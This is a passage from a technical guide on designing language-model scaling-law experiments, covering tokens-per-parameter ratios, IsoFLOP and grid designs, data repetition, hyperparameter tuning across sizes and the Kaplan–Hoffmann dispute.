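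However, the constant in the fitted curve now combines the irreducible loss, E, with a penalty for limited data. At 300 billion tokens that penalty is about 0.25, so the curve levels off at 1.94 instead of 1.69, and reporting 1.94 as E would overstate it. The runs also don't show how much additional tokens would reduce the loss, so the curve applies only to a target model trained on the same number of tokens.

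*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) lists eight sizes of GPT-3 between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens. The tokens-per-parameter ratio, D/N, therefore falls from 2,400 for the smallest model to 1.7 for the largest. Biderman and colleagues kept more of the training constant in the Pythia suite, which has eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained every model on the same data in the same order, with the same batch size of about 2.1 million tokens, so each model took 143,000 updates. They put consistency ahead of getting the best performance from each model because they wanted a suite for studying how models develop during training.

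Training every model in the ladder on the same number of tokens takes a lot of compute for the small models. A model with a hundredth of the target's parameters then takes a hundredth of the target's compute, but it would take only a ten-thousandth if both had the same ratio of tokens to parameters. Training is compute-optimal when the split between model size and data gives the lowest loss for the compute used, which usually means about 20 tokens per parameter. A model trained on more data than that is overtrained. By this rule, the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, would be compute-optimal with 1.4 billion tokens, but it was trained on over 200 times as many.

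### A fixed number of tokens per parameter

In a fixed-ratio ladder, D = kN for some constant k, so size and data grow together and a researcher can measure how the loss falls along that path. The Cerebras-GPT family, for example, has seven sizes from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 2.2 to 257 billion tokens. By the 6ND formula, the largest run took about 14,000 times as much compute as the smallest.

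Dey and colleagues chose a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter after finding it the most efficient on the Pile, as Hoffmann and colleagues had found on a different dataset. They then fitted a curve of loss against compute to the models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. The loss of the 13-billion-parameter model came within 0.5 percent, or about 0.008 nats, of the curve's projection.

This curve doesn't apply to models trained at other ratios. The Pythia models, which were trained on more tokens per parameter, have higher losses than the curve predicts for their compute. The gap shrinks as their ratio approaches 20, and is 0.3 percent for the largest model, which has 25 tokens per parameter.

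### Equal compute, and full grids

An IsoFLOP design holds compute constant within each group of runs. Hoffmann and colleagues chose nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations and trained models of many sizes at each, with the size and budget together determining the number of tokens. For each budget, the plot of loss against size (an IsoFLOP curve) is U-shaped, because models at one end are too small and models at the other get too little data. The lowest point marks the best size for that budget, which a developer needs to know to divide compute between parameters and tokens.

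An IsoFLOP curve doesn't isolate the effect of size, because larger models on the curve are trained on less data. The curve is also nearly flat around its minimum. In the equal-compute example above, the lowest loss is 2.575, at about 700 million parameters, compared with 2.580 at 1 billion. The location of the estimated minimum therefore depends on how researchers fit the curves, which a later section covers.

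An IsoFLOP collection also makes it easy to test extrapolation, because a researcher can withhold the highest budgets from the fit. Li and Maddison (2026) did this with the Hoffmann data in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*. The joint loss law fitted the complete set well, but when they fitted it only to low budgets, its predictions for the withheld runs were worse. The highest withheld budget was 50 times the highest budget used in that fit.

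A full grid trains every model size on every token count. It shows the effect of size at fixed data and of data at fixed size, and runs with the same ratio of tokens to parameters, or the same compute, lie along its diagonals. A grid can also test the additive form by showing whether the gain from a larger model is the same at every token count. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) describes Farseer, published in 2025, as the largest open grid with a single recipe at modern scale. Farseer's release has 404 runs at 25 sizes, from 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters, with ratios from 0.3 to 2,570, according to *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026).

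Compute is the obstacle, because training the largest model on the most tokens takes more of it than any other run. Researchers can skip that run and still separate the effect of size from the effect of data. They can also get results for several token counts from one long run by holding the learning rate constant and branching off short final phases in which it falls, as Bryant and Liu did in three of their experiments.

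### Why one ratio cannot separate size from data

Fixed-ratio runs are so convenient that researchers often fit the whole joint loss law to them. The fit will usually look good, but its coefficients can be nearly meaningless. To see why, substitute D = kN into the law:

L = E + A/N^α + (B/k^β)/N^β.

Both penalties are now powers of N. If the exponents are equal, the two terms merge:

L = E + ψ/N^α, where ψ = A + B/k^α.

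The losses determine E, α and ψ, but not A and B separately, because any increase in A can be offset by a decrease in B that leaves ψ unchanged.

The next table gives three pairs of A and B that have the same ψ at 20 tokens per parameter, assuming E = 1.69 and α = β = 0.31. The loss columns are for a model with 1 billion parameters.

| A | B | Loss at 20 tokens per parameter | Loss at 400 tokens per parameter |
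|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 147 | 2.595 | 2.538 |
| 400 | 400 | 2.595 | 2.440 |
| 200 | 906 | 2.595 | 2.244 |

The pairs predict the same loss at every size on a ladder trained at 20 tokens per parameter, however many models the ladder has. At 400 tokens per parameter, their predictions differ by up to 0.29 nats, and the first and last pairs would lead a developer to opposite conclusions about whether to overtrain a model.

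In practice α and β are rarely identical. With the 2022 values of 0.34 and 0.28, the two penalties fall at slightly different rates, so their sum is very close to a power law but not exactly one. At 20 tokens per parameter, the reducible losses at 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters are 1.796, 0.890 and 0.443. A power law through the first and last gives 0.892 in the middle, an error of 0.002 nats. A fit would have to detect this difference to separate the two terms, and it is about a tenth of the noise from random seeds.

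Kricheli and colleagues measure the problem by a condition number for A and B. Its square root is the uncertainty of the worst-determined combination of the two coefficients divided by that of the best-determined one. For runs at a single ratio, they proved that the condition number grows as 1/(α − β)² as the exponents approach each other, so halving the gap quadruples it. With the 2022 exponents and the 14 model sizes in their experiments, it lies between 1,000 and 10,000, which makes the worst combination 30 to 100 times as uncertain as the best. Repeating every run reduces both uncertainties by the same factor, so the condition number doesn't change.

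The proof covers four common formulas, including the one that Kaplan and colleagues used for size and data together. It holds for fits that minimize squared error or most other smooth measures of misfit. Adding a term for the interaction of size and data makes the problem worse, because when all the models share one ratio of data to size, that term is another power of N.

### How much varied ratios help

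Kricheli and colleagues also tested how the design affects predictions. They trained about 1,900 models of 5 to 77 million parameters on five collections of text and compared two sets of 120 runs. In one set, they trained ten model sizes at each of 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. In the other, they trained the same ten sizes on each of 12 token counts between 10 and 276 million, which gives ratios from roughly 0.2 to 55. They fitted four formulas to each set and used the fits to predict the same held-out runs, which had larger models, more data or both.

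The grid gave the better prediction in 97.3 percent of 1,500 comparisons. Its typical error on the held-out runs was 0.156, against 0.237 for the narrow set, even though the narrow set had the better fit to its own training runs. The two designs also led to different estimates of the best model size. In one pair of fits on Wikipedia text, the best size grew with compute C as C^0.36 for the narrow set and as C^0.68 for the grid. With a thousand times as much compute, the best model would be 12 times as large under the first estimate and 110 times as large under the second. The grid's estimate may still be wrong, since that fit put the irreducible loss at zero.

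The losing design in the experiment behind the 97.3 percent figure had 12 ratios, so the experiment compared narrow with wide coverage. The proof ranks the two designs only when one has a single ratio. The 1,500 comparisons come from 50 combinations of text, formula and training stage, each fitted from 30 random starts. They reuse the same trained models, so they don't show how much the result would vary if someone trained the models again. The grid also won less often on held-out runs close to the narrow set's ratios (72.1 percent) than on runs far from them (98.7 percent). In a preliminary experiment with ratios from 10 to 15, nearer to normal practice, the grid won only 19 of 30 comparisons, which is compatible with no advantage.

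All the models were small, shared one architecture and training recipe, and learned from English text, so Kricheli and colleagues also reanalyzed ten public collections of training results, some with models of several billion parameters. They compared predictions from subsets of equal size, some with ratios within a factor of two of each other and others with more varied ratios. The varied subsets gave better predictions in 47 percent of the comparisons in the five collections of fully trained models, and in 50 percent across all ten. In those five collections, the narrow subsets became relatively worse by 40 percent for each tenfold difference in the measure of spread. Across all ten, the estimate was only 4 percent, with an interval that includes zero. For models of 1 billion parameters and above, the results were inconclusive both in the five collections and across all ten. The mathematical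 point about a single ratio still holds, but how much varying the ratios improves predictions at large sizes is unknown.

The same analysis gives a quick test that a researcher can run before training anything. It uses the planned ratios and a rough value for β to indicate whether the condition number for A and B will stay below 100. Kricheli and colleagues applied it to 24 published designs whose ratios they could recover, and 11 passed, including the Hoffmann runs, which had ratios from 0.04 to 341. Three of the 13 failures used only one ratio, including DataDecide at 100 tokens per parameter. The OLMo ladder, which trains each size at 1 to 10 times the usual ratio of 20, also failed, with a condition number of 210.

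Most of these designs missed the threshold by less than a factor of four, which is a mild defect. The failure matters when a conclusion depends on the split between model size and data. In one of the failing studies, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter and concluded that models should get 192. Passing the test doesn't guarantee correct coefficients. The Hoffmann runs pass, but Besiroglu and colleagues estimated β as 0.37 from a reconstruction of them, instead of the published 0.28.

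### Adding a second ratio

To separate the effect of model size from that of data, Kricheli and colleagues recommend training the same widely spaced sizes at two token-to-parameter ratios that are far apart, with half the runs at each. In their example of 20 runs, ten use 20 tokens per parameter and ten use 400. Adding a third ratio between the two makes the effects slightly harder to separate, but lets the researcher check whether the formula fits at all.

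At every size, a run at a ratio of 400 takes 20 times the compute of a run at 20, so the runs at 400 would take 95 percent of the budget. The precision of the estimate of A depends on the quotient of the two ratios, so ratios of 5 and 100 would do as well with a quarter of the compute, provided that the formula holds at a ratio as low as 5.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, used a much cheaper design. They assumed that α and β are equal and rewrote the joint loss law in terms of compute and the ratio M = D/N:

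L = E + (a × M^(α/2) + b × M^(−α/2)) × C^(−α/2).

Here a and b are A and B multiplied by the same constant. On logarithmic axes, the reducible loss at each ratio is a straight line against compute, and changing the ratio moves the line up or down without changing its slope. In experiments with models of 11 to 411 million parameters, trained at ratios from 20 to 640 on three datasets, the lines were close to parallel.

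They fitted this formula to only five runs. Four were different model sizes trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and the fifth was the smallest size trained on 320. The fifth run took about 1 percent of the compute used for the fit. From these runs they forecast the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, or about 640 tokens per parameter. Training that model took 300 times as much compute as all five runs together.

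Because of this saving, the fit relies entirely on one model with 11 million parameters and the assumption of equal exponents to separate the effect of model size from the effect of data. If that run went badly, or if the exponents differ, every forecast at a high ratio shifts. The design passes Kricheli and colleagues' threshold if both ratios count equally, but narrowly fails it when they weight each run as the fit does.

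### When a single ratio is enough

A ladder with a single ratio of tokens to parameters works well if the target model will have the same ratio. Fixed-ratio runs can determine all three unknowns in the reduced law, and the forecast doesn't require knowing how much of ψ comes from A and how much from B. This is why Dey and colleagues could predict their largest model so closely from runs at 20 tokens per parameter.

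The researcher should then report ψ, α and E, and describe α as the rate at which loss falls when data grow in proportion to size. With the 2022 constants, the reducible loss at a fixed ratio falls roughly as N^(−0.30), although the exponent for size alone is 0.34. The researcher needs runs at more than one ratio to say how much of the improvement came from parameters and how much from data, to make forecasts for an overtrained target, or to estimate the best way to divide compute.

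### What changes when data repeat

The rules above assume enough text for every token to be new. When there isn't enough, developers train on the same text several times, and the token count D no longer fully describes the data. The description then needs both the number of unique tokens, U, and the number of repetitions after the first pass, R, where D = U × (1 + R).

Early results suggested that moderate repetition does almost no harm. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that about four passes over the same text worked almost as well as new text, and that more passes gave useful gains up to roughly 16 and none after about 40. In a more limited test, the Pythia project trained a second copy of each model on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. This version had only 207 billion tokens, so the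 models went through it about one and a half times. Biderman and colleagues saw no sign that the second pass lowered benchmark scores.

Later experiments show that the cost of repetition depends on model size. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, with up to 16 passes. They fitted the joint loss law to the single-pass runs, then used it to predict the others as if every repeated token were new. The actual losses were higher. The excess grew faster than in proportion to the number of repetitions, and it was greater for larger models and smaller datasets, as one would expect if the models were memorizing the text. Their simplest correction adds one term to the joint loss law:

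P × R × N/U,

where P is a constant to fit. Without repetition R is zero and the term disappears.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reached a similar conclusion with a different design. They trained each of five model sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 and 400 million unique tokens, tuning the number of passes and the weight decay. Under the joint loss law, the difference in loss between two amounts of data is the same for every model size. In their results this difference grew with size, so they replaced the law's additive formula with one in which size and data interact. When data is repeated, the size effect that a ladder measures is therefore specific to its dataset, even if every size is trained on the same tokens.

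If every model goes through the same text the same number of times, R and U are constant, and the penalty that Lovelace and colleagues add for repetition grows in proportion to N. The benefit of size therefore looks smaller than it would with new text.

A fixed-ratio ladder that draws on one limited collection is more treacherous. With 200 billion unique tokens and a ratio of 20, models of up to 10 billion parameters never repeat anything, while a target of 40 billion parameters needs four passes. Once repetition begins, R = kN/U − 1, and the penalty

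P × (kN/U − 1) × N/U

grows roughly as the square of the model size. It is absent from the small runs, so nothing in the fit would warn the researcher about it.

The remedy is to shrink the dataset along with the model so that every size makes the same number of passes, as the Beam developers did. The number of unique tokens is then U = kN/(1 + R), so N/U is the same at every size and the penalty is a constant, P × R × (1 + R)/k. This constant raises the curve's floor without changing its slope, so a forecast remains valid for a target with the same k and number of passes. In Lovelace and colleagues' most elaborate formula, the penalty would be only approximately constant, because size and unique data have separate exponents.

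A matched ladder can't show how many passes are best. To find that out, the researcher has to vary size, unique tokens and passes separately, and the answer can differ greatly from what the joint loss law implies. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the ordinary joint loss law predicted that 700 million parameters and ten passes would be best, while Lovelace and colleagues' version predicted 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. They trained both models, and the larger one had a loss about 0.14 nats lower. Each repetition hurts a larger model more, but a larger model also makes fewer passes for the same compute.

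The result also depends on the training settings. In Lovelace and colleagues' experiments, raising the weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the penalty from repeating data by about 70 percent. A ladder that repeats data therefore has to use the target model's weight decay, or set weight decay by the same rule that will set the target's.

Researchers who add a third axis must also decide which loss to record, because held-out loss can rise late in training when a model repeats its data. Lovelace and colleagues used the loss at the end of each run, so their penalty grows with the number of passes. Bryant and Liu used the lowest loss reached during the run. Their overfitting term, c × N^γ/U^δ, does not depend on the number of passes, since a researcher who stops at the lowest loss avoids the damage from later passes. Forecasts from a ladder fitted to the lowest loss will therefore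 be too optimistic for a target model that continues to the end of its planned run.

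## Keeping the training of all sizes comparable

A curve of loss against parameter count isolates the effect of size only if every model comes about equally close to the best loss possible for its size and data. If the training settings suit some sizes better than others, the curve also reflects differences in tuning. The best learning rate and batch size change with model size and length of training, so giving every model identical settings doesn't solve the problem.

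The direction of the error depends on which models have the worse settings. The table is based on extrapolating losses at 100 million and 1 billion parameters to 10 billion. Each starting loss is the joint loss law's prediction, with the 2022 constants and 20 tokens per parameter, plus any excess from poor tuning. The extrapolation follows a power law through the two reducible losses, taking E as known. A well-trained model with 10 billion parameters would have a loss of 2.133.

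| Excess loss from poor tuning | Fitted exponent | Forecast at 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.305 | 2.131 |
| 0.10 at 100 million only | 0.328 | 2.108 |
| 0.10 at 1 billion only | 0.259 | 2.236 |
| 10 percent of the reducible loss at both | 0.305 | 2.175 |

If only the small model is badly tuned, the slope is too steep and the forecast too optimistic. Bad tuning of only the large model has the opposite effect. If bad tuning raises the loss by the same percentage at both sizes, the exponent doesn't change, and the forecast is right for a target model that is equally badly tuned.

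### Settings that depend on size and run length

A learning rate that is too high makes training unstable, and one that is too low leaves the model far from its best loss when the data run out. Larger models and longer runs generally need a lower rate. With the batch size fixed, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) found in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* that the best rate fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of updates, so a run four times as long needs about half the rate.

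The batch size is the number of tokens the model processes before each update. Kaplan and colleagues used about 524,000 tokens for every size. With that batch, a model of 10 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens gets only about 380 updates. A larger batch gives a more accurate update, but beyond some point the extra accuracy is worth less than the data it uses. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe the waste with the formula

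D = D_min × (1 + B/B_crit).

Here B is the batch size (not the coefficient in the joint loss law), D_min is the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss with an efficient batch, and B_crit is the critical batch size, at which the model needs twice D_min. They found that B_crit grows roughly as the square root of D_min and doesn't depend on model size. Suppose the largest model on a fixed-ratio ladder uses a tenth of its critical batch size, so it needs 10 percent more tokens than D_min. A model with a hundredth of the parameters and data has a critical batch size about ten times smaller, so with the same batch it needs about 100 percent more than its own D_min.

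Batches can also be too small. In Bergsma and colleagues' tests of a 610-million-parameter model at default settings, the loss was 2.595 with 63 sequences per batch, 2.563 with 252 and 2.649 with 2,016. The formula above implies that a batch of one is best, so it can't explain why the loss was higher with 63 sequences than with 252. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) addresses this mismatch with a loss law that replaces the token count with the number of updates and the batch size, and reproduces how the best batch size grows with data.

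Small batches cause trouble partly because of AdamW, the standard optimizer. It divides each update by the square root of a running average of the squared gradients, and a setting called β₂ determines how far back that average reaches. Small batches make the gradients noisier, so the average has to reach further back, which takes a higher β₂. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reports poor results at small batch sizes with the common value of 0.95 and better ones with 0.99 or 0.999.

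Most runs begin with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from near zero to its peak. A warm-up of fixed length can take up most of a small model's training. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the parameter count, which is 5 percent of a run that trains on 20 tokens per parameter.

Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every update, so the influence of old updates fades. With a learning rate η and a weight decay λ, the final weights are roughly an average of the updates over the last 1/(ηλ) steps. As a fraction of the whole run, this is

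τ = B/(ηλD).

Bergsma and colleagues trained hundreds of models at 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter (D/N) and found that the best τ falls roughly as (D/N)^(−0.5). On a fixed-ratio ladder τ should therefore stay constant, so the product of learning rate and weight decay, ηλ, has to fall in inverse proportion to the number of updates. Getting this wrong made little difference in one of their tests, where tuning the weight decay of a 111-million-parameter model at 200 tokens per parameter lowered the loss only from 2.810 to 2.805.

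### Matching the decay to the length of the run

After the warm-up, the learning rate has to stay high for a while to make progress and then fall so that the weights can settle. The popular cosine schedule lowers it along half a cosine wave and reaches the minimum at the last step, so the researcher has to fix the length of the run in advance. A loss measured halfway through is higher than the final loss of a run planned to end there, because the learning rate is still high.

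The early part of a long run can't simply replace a short run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested 4,842 schedules in which the learning rate could drop at any of a series of fixed points, and picked the best for each of five run lengths. The best schedule for a short run was never the beginning of the best schedule for a longer one.

The warm-up, constant rate, then decay schedule (often called warmup-stable-decay, or WSD) avoids most of the extra compute that separate runs would need, because short decay phases can branch off from one long run at a constant rate. Each branch counts as a finished model with its own token count. Lourie and colleagues saved eight copies of each model at equal intervals and decayed each one over 25 percent more steps, so the decay made up the last 20 percent of its training. If the main run takes one unit of compute, the eight decays add 1.125 units, for a total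 of 2.125. Eight separate runs of the same lengths would take 5.625 units.

This approach makes all eight models share a peak learning rate, which can't be the best for every training length. Lourie and colleagues dealt with this by training many configurations and choosing the best one for each token count. They also left the two shortest token counts out of their fits, which noticeably improved the forecasts. The schedule itself seems to hurt performance only slightly. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* compares schedules and concludes that cosine was best but that WSD "isn't terrible".

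The final learning rate needs to be comparable too. Many developers end at a tenth of the peak, so a run with a high peak also ends at a high rate. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, found that this makes lower peaks look better than they are. They used the same very low final rate for every run.

### The Kaplan–Hoffmann dispute

Unequal training contributed to the best-known disagreement in the field. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best parameter count for a compute budget C grows as C^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that it grows as C^0.50. With a hundred times as much compute, the best model would be 29 times as large and trained on 3.5 times as much data under the first rule, but ten times as large and trained on ten times as much data under the second.

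Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule explained why their scaling exponent differed from that of Kaplan and colleagues. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every run, so the learning rate had hardly fallen by the time most small runs reached their most compute-efficient point. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a schedule that doesn't match the length of training raises the loss, but they didn't show that it changes the exponent.

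Porian and colleagues tested this explanation by reproducing the original result and then correcting one thing at a time. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 to 901 million parameters, on two datasets, in more than 900 runs. The table gives the exponent of the best parameter count after each step.

| Training and analysis | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.864 | 0.835 |
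| Count the last layer's compute | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Match a cosine decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The starting point is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 with a theoretical correction for their large batches.

The largest change came from counting the compute of the last layer (the unembedding matrix), which Kaplan and colleagues left out. That layer accounts for about 10 percent of the compute for the largest models in the reproduction and about 90 percent for the smallest. The second change came from the warm-up, which lasted about 1.57 billion tokens at every size. Small models had to train on more data than they would otherwise have needed to get past it, so the best model size at a low budget looked too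 small and the exponent too large.

Matching the learning-rate decay to each run moved the exponent by only about 0.03. Choosing the learning rate, batch size and β₂ for each size, the final correction, brought the exponent to about 0.50 even with the learning rate held constant during each run. A mismatched schedule therefore wasn't the main cause of the dispute.

Shortening the warm-up and tuning the optimizer each lowered the best loss by up to 0.5 nats at low compute but made no significant difference at high compute, so without these corrections the slope is biased toward being too steep. Porian and colleagues also found that the original curve of loss against compute nearly coincided with the fully corrected one. The small runs had losses that were too high, but the original analysis also undercounted their compute, and the two errors largely cancelled. A smooth loss curve that looks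 accurate therefore doesn't prove that the small models were well trained.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) addressed the dispute mainly by calculating what Kaplan and colleagues would have measured if the joint loss law were true. They first estimated how the number of non-embedding parameters relates to the total. In their formula, embeddings make up half of a model with about 10 million other parameters. They then simulated training curves for 20 models in Kaplan and colleagues' size range and fitted a power law that excluded the embeddings. The fitted exponent was 0.74 with the 2022 constants and 0.78 with Besiroglu and colleagues' revised constants, although the true exponent in the simulation was close to 0.5.

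They checked the calculation on five tiny models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. Using one learning rate for every size, instead of the best one for each, raised the exponent from 0.49 to 0.58. That effect is smaller than the effect of leaving out the embeddings, but over a thousandfold increase in compute it still nearly doubles the recommended model size.

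The two accounts agree that the main cause was how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters and compute at small scale, and that the decay schedule mattered little. But Pearce and Song explain the published exponent of 0.73 almost entirely by counting, while Porian and colleagues could reproduce it, at 0.717, only when they also used the long warm-up. Porian and colleagues' experiments are the stronger evidence because they covered roughly the original range of compute, whereas Pearce and Song's tiny models read only 16 tokens of context at a time.

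All of these problems shrink as models get larger. The unembedding matrix becomes a small part of the model, a fixed warm-up becomes a small part of the run, and the loss becomes less sensitive to the settings. The problems have the largest effect at the bottom of a ladder, where most of the runs are.

### How much tuning small models need

Lourie and colleagues measured how many combinations of settings a researcher has to try before a scaling law appears. They fitted the joint loss law to models of about 4, 8, 17 and 34 million effective parameters, used models of 67 and 134 million to make decisions about the method, and kept those of 268 million for the final test. At each size they drew random combinations of seven settings: batch size, learning rate, weight decay, warm-up length, two averaging constants in AdamW, and one constant in the encoding of word positions. They drew from wide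 ranges, for example from 0.00001 to 0.1 for the learning rate.

They then repeated the fit with the best results from searches of different sizes.

| Configurations tried per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate a law reliably |
| 64 | A clear law that extrapolates poorly |
| 256 | An accurate law |

With the full search of more than 800 configurations at each fitted size, the typical error at 268 million parameters was about 0.004 bits per character. (This unit is the loss per character of text, with logarithms to base 2.)

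Small models need so much searching because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random configurations therefore has a 28 percent chance of finding at least one that good with the smaller model and a 73 percent chance with the larger one. Reaching 73 percent with the smaller model takes 16 tries. Giving every size the same number of tries leaves the small models less well tuned, which makes the curve too steep.

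Coming within 0.1 bits per character is also a loose standard. At four characters per token, that is almost 0.3 nats per token, far more than the differences a ladder has to detect. This helps explain why 64 configurations still gave a poor forecast, even though they almost always include one that close.

The difficulty of finding good hyperparameters also depends on their effective number, which is lower for larger models. Lourie and colleagues calculate, ignoring random noise, that a search that needs 100 runs with two effective hyperparameters needs about 14 with one and 858 with three. The gap between good and typical configurations closed only when the parameter count and the amount of data were both large, and increasing either alone did little to make good settings common.

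Other refinements had less effect on whether a law appeared at all, but they made it much more precise. Choosing the best configuration separately for each token count halved the mean squared error on the test models, and adding the final learning-rate decay cut it by 98 percent. This is consistent with the finding that decay hardly affects the Kaplan–Hoffmann exponent, because that exponent describes how to divide compute between model size and data, whereas Lourie and colleagues were forecasting the loss itself. Porian and colleagues likewise found that decay lowers the loss by more as compute grows, so a ladder trained at a constant learning rate would poorly forecast the loss of a target model trained with decay.

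These results suggest that models below 100 million parameters can give reliable scaling laws if enough configurations are tried at each size. A common view is that such models are too small. *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws*, a 2025 survey by Margaret Li, Sneha Kudugunta and Luke Zettlemoyer that Lourie and colleagues cite, found laws built on them unreliable. The two findings are compatible, because most researchers try far fewer than 256 configurations per size, and with so few, the small models do give unreliable laws. A thorough search takes little compute at this scale. If every model gets the same number of tokens per parameter, 256 runs at each of the four fitted sizes take about a third of the compute of a single run at 1 billion parameters.

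This success was shown only for a test model eight times as large as the largest model in the fit. When Lourie and colleagues fitted separate laws to independent samples of 128 runs per size, the laws agreed near the data but diverged as they were extrapolated further, mainly because their estimates of the irreducible loss differed. The figure of 256 also comes from one architecture, one dataset and very wide search ranges. Someone who already knows a good learning rate to within a factor of three would need fewer runs.

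### Three ways to set the hyperparameters

Searching for the best training settings at every size is the most direct method and relies on the fewest assumptions. It is practical for the smallest models but soon takes too much compute as size grows. Porian and colleagues searched mainly on models of 5 to 108 million parameters, which took more compute than one of their full scaling experiments with a constant learning rate (2.0 × 10²⁰ operations against 1.5 × 10²⁰). They concluded afterwards that searching on models of up to 57 million parameters would have been enough, and would have taken about a fourteenth of the compute.

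The next method fits a rule to the best settings found at small sizes and extends it upward. The most thorough attempt is the Step Law. Li and colleagues trained 3,700 models, using nearly a million GPU-hours, over a grid of learning rates and batch sizes. They arrived at

η = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307 and B = 0.58 × D^0.571,

where N excludes embeddings and B is in tokens. On a ladder with 20 tokens per parameter, the formulas give the following settings. The last row goes ten times beyond the largest model they trained for the fit and test.

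| Parameters | Learning rate | Batch size | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.0025 | 119,000 tokens | 17,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.0010 | 442,000 tokens | 45,000 |
| 10 billion | 0.0004 | 1,645,000 tokens | 122,000 |

To test the Step Law, Li and colleagues trained 120 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. The loss at the Step Law's settings was 0.09 percent above the best they found, compared with 0.37 to 0.95 percent for four earlier rules. The comparison gives the Step Law an advantage, because the other rules came from different datasets and training setups. Even the largest gap is only about 0.02 nats on a loss of 2.3, about as much as a change of random seed produces. The loss is nearly flat around the best settings at this size, so a rule can be somewhat wrong without raising the loss much.

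The fitted rules agree better when the ratio of data to parameters is fixed along the ladder than when it varies. Suppose weight decay is constant and the batch size follows the Step Law. Bergsma and colleagues' rule for τ then implies that the best learning rate falls as N^(−0.43) at a fixed ratio, and the Step Law gives N^(−0.41). If the data grow tenfold at a fixed model size, the Step Law doubles the learning rate, while the rule for τ raises it by about a fifth. The square-root rule of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, who also adjust weight decay, lowers the learning rate by about 40 percent. A researcher who varies the ratio should therefore check the learning rate at the lowest and highest ratios, and should take all the settings from one source instead of combining rules.

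The remaining method changes how the network is set up so that the best settings stay the same as it grows. In a standard network, the internal signals grow with width during training, and a learning rate that suits a narrow model is too high for a wide one. Maximal update parametrization (μP) treats each model as an approximation to an infinitely wide one, and scales the initial weights and learning rates so that training would still work at infinite width. For the weight matrices inside the layers, it makes both the learning rate and the variance of the initial weights inversely proportional to width. The researcher tunes a small model once and uses these rules to carry its settings over to the larger ones.

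μP covers width only. Mlodozeniec and colleagues extended earlier work on depth into a set of rules called Complete(d)P, which also covers batch size and length of training. Suppose the width and depth both double, the data grow eightfold and the batch doubles. In one version of the rules:

- The learning rate for the layers' matrices halves because of the width and halves again because of the longer run, since the factor for batch and data is √(2/8).
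- Their weight decay doubles because of the width and halves because of the run, so it doesn't change.
- Each layer's contribution to the running signal halves, because there are twice as many layers.

They tuned a model of 50 million parameters on 1.6 billion tokens and carried the settings over to runs with about 600 times the compute without retuning. When they left out the rule for longer runs, the large models did worse and the fitted curve leveled off at a higher loss. The settings suited the small models, so the slope came out too shallow, which is the opposite of the usual bias.

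It is less certain how precisely the settings transfer. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also tuned each type of module separately. At the small scale, a model with one shared set of values needed 2.3 times as much training to match the result, but at the largest scale it needed only 1.32 times as much. They couldn't tell whether imperfect transfer caused the drop. All their experiments used one dataset and a cosine schedule.

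According to Marin, Delphi, the open ladder from 2026, follows the Complete(d)P parametrization but adds a fitted correction, which multiplies the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3 for a run of T tokens, where T₀ is 2.5 billion. For the largest run, with 600 billion tokens, this factor is 0.19, whereas an exponent of 0.5 would make it 0.06. Delphi's optimizer keeps the overall size of each weight matrix at its initial value, so it needs no weight decay. The learning rate warms up over the first 10 percent of the run and decays to zero over the last 20 percent. The forecast for the largest run was off by less than 0.2 percent, which would be unlikely if the learning-rate rule had suited that run much less well than the smaller ones.

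In practice the methods work best together, with a wide search at the smallest sizes, a rule or parametrization to extend the result to larger ones, and a few checks along the way. Porian and colleagues checked their fitted rules with an extra search at 220 million parameters and again at 901 million. A check that takes less compute is to retrain a middle model and the largest one the compute budget allows at half and at twice the prescribed learning rate. If either change lowers the loss by more than a new random seed would, the rule no longer works well at that size, and the models around it need new settings before they are included in the fit.

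## Measuring performance at each size: loss and benchmark scores

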